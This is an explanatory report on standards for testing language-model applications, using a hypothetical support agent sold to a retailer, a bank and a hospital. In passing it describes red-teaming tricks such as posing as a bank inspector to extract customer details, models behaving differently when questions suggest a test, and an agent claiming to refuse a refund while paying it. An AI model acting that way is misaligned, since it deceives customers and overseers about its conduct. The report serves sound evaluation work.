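# Setting Standards for Testing Language Models Across Customers and Industries

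## What is tested when a language model is put to work, and who relies on the result?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. A few companies, called developers, train the most capable models. Other companies, called vendors, add their own instructions, data and software to a developer's model and sell the resulting application to organisations that need it for daily work. These buyers depend on claims about how the application behaves, but few can check them. The British trade association techUK observes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (DSIT is the UK's science and technology ministry) that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. It adds that investors now require evidence of testing and oversight, and that insurers weigh such evidence when they decide on cover.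 Outside testers already sell services to meet this demand, but they share few rules about what to test or how to report the results.

Suppose a vendor builds a customer-support agent on one developer's model and sells it to a retailer, a bank and a hospital. An agent is an application whose model can act as well as write, by sending commands to other software, called its tools. The retailer uses the agent to answer questions about deliveries and to pay refunds of up to £100. The bank uses it to explain charges and block lost cards. The hospital uses it to book appointments and to pass questions about symptoms to a nurse.

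### Testing the model and testing the application

The developer controls only part of what the agent does. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the large language model (LLM) from the instructions, documents and filters around it. An agent also has tools, and at the bank each of these parts can fail in its own way.

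| Part of the agent | Who controls it | A possible failure at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | It invents a fee that does not exist |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) | Vendor | Vague wording lets the agent give investment advice |
| Knowledge base (documents the agent searches before it answers) | Bank and vendor | The agent quotes last year's charges |
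| Tools | Vendor | A faulty account look-up returns another customer's balance |
| Input and output filters | Vendor | An account number passes through in a reply |

A developer that tests its model before it is built into an application can measure how often the model states falsehoods or yields to well-known tricks, but not whether the bank's agent will show one customer another's balance, because the model has no bank records to reveal at that stage. IMDA offers no standard benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) for data leakage because what an application can leak depends on the data it can reach, and a public set of questions cannot be tailored to each application's data.

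The vendor's additions can also change how the model itself behaves. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing whole applications, cites several studies that show this. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety behaviour. An and colleagues found in 2025 that connecting a model to a searchable store of documents can make it less safe, and two other teams found that small changes to the system prompt can do the same. A vendor therefore cannot simply pass on the developer's test report as its own. The product may also do better than the bare model, since a good output filter may stop answers that would have failed the test.

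Even a test of the whole application can miss a fault inside it. IMDA distinguishes output testing, which covers only what the user would see, from component testing, which checks the steps in between. The retailer's agent might state the correct returns period even though its search had fetched an irrelevant document, and the next question would then expose the fault. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a 2025 pilot that matched 17 organisations using language-model applications with 16 outside testing firms. One participant, Changi General Hospital in Singapore, had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up. The tester, Softserve, compared the facts the model had extracted with a version approved by a human expert. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to find the correct recommendation.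 Softserve could thus trace an error in the final summary to the step that caused it. Component testing requires more work and more access, and the foundation recommends it mainly where the stakes are high.

### Words for checking the agent

People in the field use "audit", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" almost interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology. Two vendors can therefore make the same claim to the bank but mean quite different kinds of work.

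Verification checks an agent against a written specification. The retailer's might state that refunds go only to the card used for payment and never exceed £100. A tester can verify the agent by sending it several hundred refund requests and counting the breaches. Validation checks whether an agent that meets its specification also serves its intended use. Suppose the hospital's specification lists forty symptoms that must trigger a hand-over to a nurse, and the agent hands over all forty, so it passes verification. If a patient then writes that her face "feels odd", and the agent offers her an appointment in three weeks, it fails validation, because the list was too short for real patients. The international vocabulary in ISO/IEC (2020), from the two main global standards bodies, defines verification slightly differently, as confirming a claim about results already obtained, and validation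 as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Under either set of definitions, a perfect record against the hospital's list does not establish how the agent will treat future patients.

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms and covers any measurement of how the agent behaves, with or without a pass mark. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is evaluation in which people or programs try to make the agent break its rules, for instance by posing as a bank inspector who needs a customer's details. Bogen distinguishes two purposes that call for different people. A search for unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers with few constraints, whereas a check on a known safeguard may need specialists and a fixed protocol. IMDA also counts tests with harmless simulated customers as red teaming. The bank therefore learns very little from being told only that a firm has "red-teamed"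 an agent.

An audit gathers evidence about the agent, or the company behind it, and judges that evidence against requirements set beforehand. An auditor might read the vendor's records to see who approved a higher refund limit and whether anyone fixed the failures from the last test. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the agent, or the vendor's way of managing it, meets a named standard. ISO/IEC add that certification is not in itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation applies to the testing firm, never to the agent. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as an authoritative body examining the firm and confirming that it can do this work competently, impartially and consistently. The bank wants all this work to provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a stated claim that it cannot check for itself.

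### First, second and third parties

Who runs a test matters as much as what kind of test it is. ISO and IEC call it first-party activity when the vendor tests its own agent, or when a consultant does so on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A report from an outside firm is therefore not necessarily independent. A bank that tests the agent before signing a contract carries out second-party testing, because it has a user's interest in the result, and so does a consultant working under the bank's control. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no interest in the agent as a user.

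Writers on AI often define second and third parties differently from ISO and IEC. Bogen reports a common usage in which "second party" means a reviewer under contract to the company being reviewed. A vendor might, for example, pay a firm that specialises in adversarial testing but not control it. ISO and IEC would call the firm's work third-party if the firm has no interest as a user, but under the usage Bogen describes, it is second-party. A bank that reads "independent third-party test" in a sales brochure should find out who hired the tester, who chose the questions and who could withhold the findings. Bogen treats such matters of control as more informative than the label.

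### How established industries pass trust along

*BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, published by the British national standards body, BSI, notes that every industry has some form of this checking. In a mature industry, it works as a chain. For example, a standards body specifies how much current may leak from an electric kettle and how a laboratory must measure it. An accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, instruments and freedom from pressure. The laboratory measures the kettle and issues a report, and a shop relies on that report when it stocks the kettle. The shop's buyer has never met the laboratory, but she needs to trust only one accreditation body, which is far easier than judging every laboratory in the market.

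Applying the chain to the support agent requires settling questions that are already settled for a kettle. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certification scheme describes the object to assess, the requirements it must meet and the method of assessment. A model number identifies a kettle, but identifying the agent means specifying its model version, prompt, documents, tools and filters, and the vendor can change any of these in an afternoon. The requirement must also be worded so that two testers would apply it the same way. Testers cannot apply "does not give medical advice" consistently until someone decides whether "drink plenty of water" is medical advice.

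Parts of this chain are still being developed for AI. UKAS, the British accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI. Such certification would give the bank some information about the vendor's management, but less about how the agent will behave when a customer lies to it. In September 2025 the UK government found some certificates of competence in AI assurance on the market, but none from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It judged the available standards too few and too narrow for accreditation to raise quality much in the near term. An accreditation body needs a written method to examine a tester against, so a lack of suitable standards weakens every later step in the chain.

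### What a shared standard would save

Good and bad products look alike to a buyer before purchase, because a careful vendor and a careless one can both call their agents safe. If the bank cannot tell them apart, it has no reason to pay more for the careful vendor's agent, and that vendor cannot recover the cost of its testing. Hiring a tester does not remove the problem, because the bank then has to judge the tester. The UK government counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and concedes that the quality of what they sell is unclear.

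Buyers also ask about different things. In the AI Verify Foundation's tally of risks from the Singapore pilot, inaccuracy appears for 15 of the 17 applications and security for only 3. Testers also used different measures. Standard Chartered's tester counted invented and contradictory statements in draft emails to wealthy clients, while a tester at Changi Airport measured how often the visitors' chatbot refused questions that it should have answered. Nobody can rank the two applications from these results, but there is no need to. Different measures become a problem when a bank compares two support agents whose vendors hired different testers. If one agent scores 98 per cent on ordinary questions and the other scores 90 per cent under attack, the agent with the higher score may well be the worse one.

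Using the same name for a measure does not solve this problem. The foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which describes how well an answer matches its source documents. Some testers count an answer as faithful only if the documents support it, while others require only that the documents do not contradict it. Suppose the retailer's agent promises a refund within five days, but the returns policy mentions no period. The answer is faithful under the second definition but not the first.

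Testing separately for each buyer repeats work. Many tests in the pilot took the tester and the deploying organisation a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Deciding what to test and how took so much of that time that most testers ran only a few hundred cases. Suppose a vendor has *n* buyers, and each test has a common part that takes *c* hours and a buyer-specific part that takes *s* hours. Separate tests take *n*(*c* + *s*) hours. If all the buyers accept one result for the common part, the total falls to *c* + *ns*, a saving of (*n* − 1)*c*. If we assume, for illustration, that 45 hours of a 75-hour test are common, three buyers need 135 hours instead of 225, and thirty need 945 instead of 2,250. This saving depends on the common result being valid for every buyer, which the evidence on prompts and document stores gives some reason to doubt.

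Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that when several companies supply one product, a standard also settles which of them handles which function and gives each a way to check the others. Without one, he writes, they operate "on the honor system". If the bank's agent leaks a balance, the developer can blame the vendor's filter and the vendor can blame the model. Yoo doubts that a single standard could govern uses as different as driving and health care, though he allows that some core requirements might apply across several industries. IMDA likewise rejects a universal pass mark but recommends shared benchmarks where many applications face the same situation, because they reduce the work and give a common point of comparison. The two positions are compatible if the shared part is mainly definitions, test methods and a report format. Participants in the Singapore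 pilot similarly asked for industry standards on what to test and how, with accreditation for testing.

### How a shared standard could mislead

Standards tend to cover what is easy to measure first, which in this field is often not what buyers most need to know. Ready-made benchmarks were used in only 5 of the 17 pilot cases, chiefly for general risks such as toxic content. They did not suit the risk that worried most participants, inaccurate answers from an organisation's own documents. IMDA's recommended benchmarks cover general and legal knowledge, undesirable content and adversarial prompts, but IMDA leaves each organisation to test for bias in decisions and data leakage in its own way. A certificate based only on those benchmarks could show that the bank's agent avoids offensive language without showing whether it keeps accounts private.

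An average score can hide the most important failure. The foundation describes a score for medical summaries that gives every fact equal weight, so a summary of a colonoscopy report can score well even if it omits the number of polyps. Once money depends on a score, vendors also have reason to focus on raising it. Bogen warns that this can divert effort from fixing the underlying fault until the score becomes meaningless, and that an arbitrary threshold creates false confidence in whatever passes it. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. The government also fears that certifying methods too early would imply that experts agree when they do not.

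That is a reason to be careful about what a certificate covers, but a weaker reason to have no standard at all, because buyers would then rely on whatever measures each vendor chose. Bogen proposes that assessors record the relevant harms their test did not cover and revisit their thresholds as knowledge improves. The bank's certificate would then list data leakage as untested on the same page as the pass.

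## Who writes the standards, and what does each one certify?

A vendor can truthfully call itself certified even if nobody outside the company has ever tested its agent. The best-known certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI. Other documents describe how to carry out a test, and most of them are voluntary guidance or drafts. The public standards offer the least on how the agent behaves, which is buyers' main concern. A US government programme has begun to publish scores for some models, but it does not certify them.

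### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a company

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits, and they must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Similarly, firms that test computer security can seek accreditation from the industry body CREST. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

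In a hypothetical audit of the support agent's vendor, the auditor asks who is responsible for refunds, and the vendor names a manager. The vendor's list of risks includes "agent refunds more than £100". The vendor tests for this every month, and last month the agent overpaid in 3 of 200 simulated conversations. The manager recorded the result, judged that the losses would be small and arranged for the retailer's staff to check large refunds by hand. The vendor has carried out every duty on Bologa's list, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate for an agent. The auditor could therefore find that the vendor conforms, although the agent broke its own rule in 1.5 per cent of the tests.

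The certificate may also cover less than the bank assumes. Bologa notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. A developer's certificate does not cover the vendor that built an agent on its model, and the vendor's certificate may cover a different product. The bank needs to check the certificate's scope as well as the name on it.

Bologa argues that evidence of an outside audit is enough to make ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". She grants that certification does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent anyone from misusing Claude. She gives no figures on whether certified companies' products fail less often than others, which the bank would want to know before paying more for a certified product. The audit can still expose a vendor that has nobody in charge of refunds and keeps no record of past failures.

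The chain of trust behind this certificate is more complete than when the UK government published its roadmap in 2025. In January 2026, UKAS accredited BSI as the first certification body under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme, so a British buyer can now trace a BSI certificate back to an accreditation body, as a shop can with a kettle's certificate. But the BSI certificate is based on an audit of the vendor's management, whereas the kettle's is based on a measurement of the kettle itself.

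### Standards for how to test

ISO and IEC cover testing in a separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, which has parts on red teaming and on systems that respond to prompts. Those topics are much closer to the support agent's risks. ISO and IEC develop each part separately, so one part can be published while another is a committee draft whose wording may still change. A tester that claims to follow ISO/IEC 42119 should therefore name the part, the edition and its stage of approval.

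The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants to add a broader standard to this family. Its *Outline* (2025) proposes a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that would define terms and guide organisations in choosing objectives, making them measurable, finding staff and money, and reporting results. It would not prescribe methods, which NIST says are changing too fast to standardise. NIST adds that testers generally cannot prove mathematically that a large model meets its specification, and that their results often show tendencies rather than certainties. An appendix would summarise current methods, though NIST expects it to be incomplete.

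The definitions could help the bank even without methods. NIST reserves "testing" for evaluation that follows a specified and repeatable procedure. By that definition, a firm that spends a week improvising tricks against the agent is doing evaluation that doesn't count as testing. Like Bogen, NIST finds that people in AI use "red teaming" inconsistently, and it wants the standard to avoid this. It also gives the example of an organisation that defines security as the security of the model alone. That organisation's findings would miss the infrastructure around the model, and so would not describe the security of the system it runs.

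NIST wants reports to explain what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they generalise and how they may change over time. These explanations would make a report easier to judge, but two reports could include them all and still be impossible to compare. One tester might ask the bank's agent 200 polite questions while another asks it 200 hostile ones, and both could fully explain their choice.

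NIST again favours flexibility in an August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation chooses test "events" and tools that produce data on whatever it wants to measure. NIST intends the method to suit anything from simple statistical models to agents. The bank could use it to plan its own test before signing a contract. The method is less useful to a vendor with thirty buyers, because it could leave the vendor facing thirty customised assessments, an expense that a shared standard should reduce.

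In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs the benchmark and scores the answers. (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft for technical staff but also asked for comments from procurement specialists and other readers of such reports. It acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and suggests that they are most useful where time, expertise or money is short. The guidance is voluntary, and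 testers who follow it receive no certificate.

### The International Network's method, step by step

The fullest public instructions for outside testers are in *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on AI 800-2 and addresses third-party evaluators in particular. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published it in July 2026. The network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of governments that includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Suppose a tester follows the document to measure how well several models answer questions about bank charges.

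The tester first writes down why it is doing the evaluation and what it wants to measure. "Finds the correct charge in a supplied price list and calculates the total" is a better description than "understands banking", which is too vague. It also shows that the tester needs to measure table reading and arithmetic separately. The tester then looks for an existing benchmark that fits. It reads some of the questions, checks that they are neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models, and considers whether the models may have seen them in training. The tester must also decide whether to use a program for grading. The network warns that automation can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can score easily, and it wants them to check the automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

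The next step is to set the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The scoring must be the same for every model, but if the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best, the tester may adjust the prompts and settings for each one. The network calls this capability elicitation. The tester should not make these adjustments using the questions that produce the final score. With 400 questions, for example, it might explore with 4, tune the prompts on 296 and keep the last 100 unseen until the end. If it tunes on those last 100, it may find a prompt that happens to suit them and report a higher score than the model would get on new questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test, but only as a starting point, since a tester with 10,000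 questions would not need 7,000 of them for tuning.

The tester records every setting, including which company hosts the model and whether its safeguards are on, since the same model may perform materially differently on two hosts. It asks each question several times, because answers can vary even with the model's randomness setting at zero. It numbers each version of its code, starts with a small trial run, and keeps complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions. Then it reads transcripts to look for faults that an average score would hide, such as the model finding the answers online, misreading the instructions, or behaving differently because something in the questions suggested a test. If the scores differ greatly from published ones, the tester investigates whether the host is running a degraded version of the model. It should report the uncertainty of the final figures.

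A bank that receives results from this process can have some confidence that the tester did not make an elementary error. It should still ask which prompts the tester used. A model's best score after much tuning may overstate how well an agent will perform on the vendor's fixed prompt. The network says that tests of typical performance must reflect how the model would perform in practice.

The larger difficulty is that the network leaves out some subjects, and the bank, the retailer or the hospital has urgent questions about most of them.

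| Outside the network's guidance | What a buyer of the support agent might want to know |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Can a caller who poses as a bank inspector obtain a customer's details? |
| Evaluation of agents | Does the agent send each refund to the right card? |
| Propensity evaluations (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) | How often does the agent volunteer investment advice? |
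| Assessment of expert capability | Does the agent recognise urgent symptoms as well as a nurse does? |
| Human uplift studies (how much better people do a task with AI than without it) | Do the bank's staff resolve complaints better with the agent's help? |
| Open-world evaluations (trials on messy, realistic tasks) | How does the agent cope with a week of real complaints? |
| Building new evaluations | Does the agent reveal anything from this bank's own records? |
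| Interpreting results | Is a score of 96 per cent good enough to go live? |

The narrow scope is sensible because the network expects automated evaluations to be among the first that a new testing firm runs, and it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. It also had no settled advice on some of the excluded subjects. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded that members agreed evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but did not agree on how. Members also could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, although a common template would help the bank compare two testers' work. For now, a tester can follow the July guidance fully without learning whether the agent resists attack.

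### Scores without certificates

NIST also runs AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that measures what models do. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it withholds from the developers, so that no model can score well by memorising the answers. Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with NIST's centre, holds back its questions for the same reason. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular test better than the skill it is meant to measure.

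NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme launched in July with three tests and results from a single model, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). The first tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video. All three involve image analysis by models that handle pictures as well as text, according to the programme's home page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Outside organisations can submit a model, or supply a private dataset and a task for models to perform on it. A public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with a measure of uncertainty. NIST hopes to expand over four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, including language, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

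NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* says readers should not expect similar performance on new data or tasks while the collection is so small. NIST also warns against presenting its reports as an endorsement of a product by the agency or the US government. A first-place result on the genomics task would give a developer no basis for recommending the model to the bank.

The bank might one day contribute some of its own past enquiries, with the customers' details removed, and learn how several leading models handle them under the same conditions. No management certificate provides that information. But unless the vendor submitted the whole agent through NIST's interface, the results would not cover the vendor's prompt, tools and filters, so they would be more useful for choosing a model than for judging the agent.

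### The case for separate guidance on general-purpose AI

NIST's proposed TEVV standard would cover every type of AI system in every sector. In a September 2025 letter, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by AI companies, asked NIST to add an appendix for advanced general-purpose AI. The Forum compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program accepts one type of image and gives one of a few answers, so a tester knows what to check. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and nobody can list in advance everything it can do or every way it could cause harm.

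The Forum is most concerned about biology and cybersecurity, where harm could be fast, widespread and irreversible. Testers in these fields need specialists with practical experience, as well as a detailed account of who might cause harm and how. The Forum also wants them to measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what a wrongdoer could already do with other tools. The new guidance would supplement existing ISO/IEC standards.

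This argument is stronger for the developer's model than for the retailer's agent, because the vendor has narrowed the agent's job. "Never refund more than £100" is as easy to specify as a rule for reading X-rays. But the agent still runs on a model that can do far more than handle refunds, and a customer may draw out abilities the vendor never meant to sell. A tester therefore has to check that the agent follows its rules and also search for behaviour that no rule covers.

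The Forum makes two shorter requests that matter more to ordinary buyers. It asks NIST to give separate approaches for models and for the systems that companies build on them. It also asks NIST to say whether the standard will cover conformity assessment, in which an assessor decides whether something meets a requirement, or only the testing that companies do while they develop and deploy a system. A developer looking for faults in its own model can change the test whenever it learns something, but an assessor needs a rule that any competent assessor would apply with the same result. Both distinctions are useful, but the Forum has an interest in the outcome, since it recommends that the guidance draw on its own reports, which reflect a consensus among its member firms. That is a reason for NIST to hear from buyers and independent testers too.

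### Speed and legitimacy

UKAS accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier 25 months after the standard appeared. If a developer replaced its model every four months, the model behind the support agent would have changed six times by then. The delay matters little for a management standard, because a duty to put someone in charge of refunds still applies when the model changes. But a standard that listed particular attacks could be out of date before anyone had accredited a tester to use it.

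The TEVV standard is far from finished. NIST announced the project in March 2025 and invited comments on the outline until September of that year. It planned to then write a full draft, take comments on it and submit it to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and the subcommittee accepts it as a project, the usual negotiations will begin, and NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. NIST calls its text a "zero draft" and hopes that starting from a thorough proposal will speed up the process and bring more people into it, though wider participation may also bring out disagreements that take longer to resolve.

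Guidance outside this system moves faster. The International Network published its document less than six months after the first draft of AI 800-2, and that document's bibliography lists AI 800-2 as an initial public draft. In November 2026, NIST released another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for superintelligence). The owners of private standards, such as the insurance-backed certificate AIUC-1, don't have to wait for national committees either.

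Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that rigid laws such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology, whereas standards gave his company a structure for managing risk. His experience supports management standards, which can last because they contain little about how any particular model behaves. It is weak evidence that a consensus standard for model behaviour could also keep up.

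The case for waiting is that a standard affects people who did not write it. In the ISO/IEC process, vendors, buyers and testers can object through their national bodies before the text is final. The network discussed evaluation with researchers and companies, but its document came from its ten members' work. The document may still influence what buyers ask for. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, already presents the document as help for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

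Formal consensus favors large developers, which can spare experts for years of meetings more easily than small vendors can. Bologa expects large companies to absorb the cost of meeting both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard for high-risk systems published in July 2026, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. NIST's zero drafts make participation slightly fairer, since anyone can email comments, but they don't reduce the cost of compliance.

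A possible compromise is to agree slowly on terms, duties and the contents of a report, and to keep test questions and attack methods in documents that experts revise often. NIST's plan to put methods in an appendix would do part of this. But its outline allows only existing ISO documents as normative references (outside documents that form part of the requirements), so the standard could not simply require testers to use the network's latest guide. If it could, whoever revised the guide would help decide which agents pass, without the consensus that gave the standard its authority. The bank can avoid some of this difficulty by naming in its vendor contract the version of the guide that the tester must follow, listing the subjects that the guide omits, and negotiating a newer version when the contract is up for renewal.

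## What can one standard fix for every customer, and what must be set for each?

The retailer, the bank and the hospital agree on much of what the support agent must never do, such as insulting a customer's religion or explaining how to make a bomb. They want different responses when a customer mentions chest pain, and only the retailer cares about refunds over £100. A horizontal standard, which applies in every industry, can set the shared requirements once. People who know the industry or the buyer have to set the rest, but the standard can specify how to write those requirements so that a tester can use them.

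### Four layers of requirements

One workable design sorts the requirements into four layers.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it might contain for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and reporting | Standards body | How to record the version tested, choose cases, check the grader and report failures |
| Common hazards | Standards body | Help with violent crime, hateful remarks, encouragement of self-harm |
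| Sector profile (additions and thresholds for one industry) | Regulator or industry body | What counts as medical advice, and how often an agent may miss an urgent symptom |
| Buyer's own rules | Buyer, with the vendor | The £100 refund limit |

The drafters can choose the right layer for each issue by asking whether it concerns all buyers, buyers in one industry, or a single buyer. Bomb-making instructions are unacceptable from any of the three agents, so they belong with the common hazards. Every hospital has to decide whether an agent may tell a patient that a symptom can wait, so that question belongs in a health-care profile. A refund of £120 is wrong only because this retailer set a limit of £100. The vendor could then reuse one test of common hazards for all its buyers and one health-care test for all its hospitals, provided the results still hold after each buyer's changes.

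Some hazards need more than one layer of rules. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, that treats revealing someone's bank-account number as a privacy violation. A bank's agent has to give account numbers to their owners, so a banking profile must add rules on who may receive which numbers. Cultural norms also differ between countries. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts and grading guidelines follow US norms. IMDA recommends the benchmark for testing harmful content in a Western context, but is developing separate ones for Singapore and South-East Asia.

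### From a written rule to a test

Each buyer starts with a sentence in a policy document. Someone must then decide what the words mean, write test cases for what the rule allows and what it doesn't, choose how to grade them, and set a pass mark. The table shows these steps for one rule per buyer. The pass marks are only illustrative.

| | Retailer | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as first written | Refund customers up to £100 | Protect account details | Do not give medical advice |
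| Rule a tester can use | Refunds on one order never total more than £100 and go only to the card that paid | Before an identity check, reveal nothing about any account; afterwards, discuss only the caller's own | Pass every message that mentions a symptom to a nurse; never name a condition, comment on medicine or say that a symptom can wait |
| Some test cases | Valid claims for £99 and £100; a claim for £101; two £60 items from one order; a request to use another card | A verified customer asks for her balance; her husband asks for it; a "bank inspector" asks for it | "Please move my appointment, and the chest pain is back"; a booking request with no symptom |
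| Grading rule | A program reads the payment log | A program searches for planted balances, and a person reads the replies | Two nurses grade each reply separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Pass mark | No payment breaks the rule; the agent refuses at most 2 per cent of valid claims | No disclosure; the agent refuses at most 2 per cent of verified customers | No missed symptom; the agent sends at most 5 per cent of plain bookings to a nurse |

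The retailer's rule did not say whether the refund limit applied to an item or an order, and nobody noticed until someone wrote a test case with two £60 items. Each refund is below the limit, but the £120 total is above it. The grader reads the payment log because the agent could tell a customer it had refused a refund and then pay it anyway. The vendor could also build the limit into the refund tool, which would then reject a £101 refund whatever the model wrote. A tester would still check the tool, but could spend more of the budget on testing whether the agent pays the right people.

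At the bank, the tester creates fictitious accounts with unusual balances, such as £4,183.27, so that a program can search every reply for those figures. A person also reads the replies, because the program would miss "a little over four thousand pounds". The tester also needs to know whether "yes, she banks with us" counts as a disclosure, and under the rewritten rule it does.

Each buyer also has a limit on unnecessary refusals or hand-overs. Without it, an agent that refused everybody would look safest. The limit matters most at the hospital, where an agent that passed every booking to a nurse would never miss a symptom but would save the nurses no work.

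A grader needs another step when a reply contains several facts. IMDA gives the example of an answer about returning headphones, which it splits into five separate claims, including the 14-day limit, who pays for postage and when the refund will arrive. The tester then calculates two scores:

- precision = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the reply
- completeness = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the expected answer

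If the expected answer contains eight claims and the retailer's agent makes five, four of them accurate, its precision is 80 per cent and its completeness is 50 per cent. IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision first, since users can ask again. That is reasonable for delivery times but less so for postage costs, because a customer who has never heard of the charge will not know to ask about it. The retailer could therefore list a few claims that every answer about returns must contain.

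### Policies too vague to verify

Suppose the retailer's policy had instead required the agent to "be reasonable about late returns". Two testers read the same 100 conversations. One accepts any reply that politely quotes the 30-day limit, and passes 94 of them. The other thinks a customer who spent the month in hospital deserves an exception, and passes 81. If the pass mark is 90, the agent passes with the first tester and fails with the second. Running another thousand conversations would not help, because the testers disagree about what the rule requires, not about what the agent did.

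The retailer could replace the word "reasonable" with specific conditions, such as accepting returns for up to 45 days if the customer gives a medical reason. Or it could keep the word and say who decides what is reasonable, such as a majority of three trained reviewers. Using reviewers is slower and more expensive, but it still gives the tester a standard to apply.

Three human raters labeled each reply that MLCommons used to train its automatic graders, and Ghosh and colleagues took the majority label. The raters had written instructions to judge the reply and not the question, to set aside their own views, and generally to mark a truly ambiguous reply as harmless. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues list clearer instructions for raters among the improvements the benchmark needs. A buyer that writes only one line of policy should expect more disagreement among raters than Ghosh and colleagues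 had.

Some aims should stay broad. "Treat customers with respect" would lose much of its meaning if reduced to a list of banned phrases. The retailer can ask customers whether they felt respected, which would be useful validation, but a certificate could not state that the agent had met a specification for respect.

### The same questions for everyone, or different ones

Three existing designs divide these decisions differently. MLCommons asks every system the same questions. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 hazards, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex crime, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and other self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five usually do other kinds of harm: non-violent crime, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The remaining two are sexual content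 and specialised advice about health, money, law or elections. The official English test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Developers can practise on another 12,000 drawn from the same pool. MLCommons added a French version in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

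Several language models grade the replies together. MLCommons does not reveal which ones, because a developer could use a copy of the grader to filter its own system's replies and earn a perfect score even if the system isn't perfectly safe.

The questions are written as if by people who ask outright for something harmful or use simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They do not represent expert attacks, and each test is a single question and reply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in standard use, but that every model tested did worse when testers tried to break its safeguards.

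The section on specialised advice could mislead the hospital. Raters accept medical, financial or legal advice if it comes with a disclaimer, and they do not judge its accuracy. "You can stop your blood-pressure tablets if you feel well, but check with your doctor" would pass, although it breaks the hospital's rule. Ghosh and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by classing specialised advice and sexual content as contextual hazards, which an organisation can leave out where they do not apply. The hospital could replace the specialised-advice section with a test from a health-care profile and keep the other eleven hazards.

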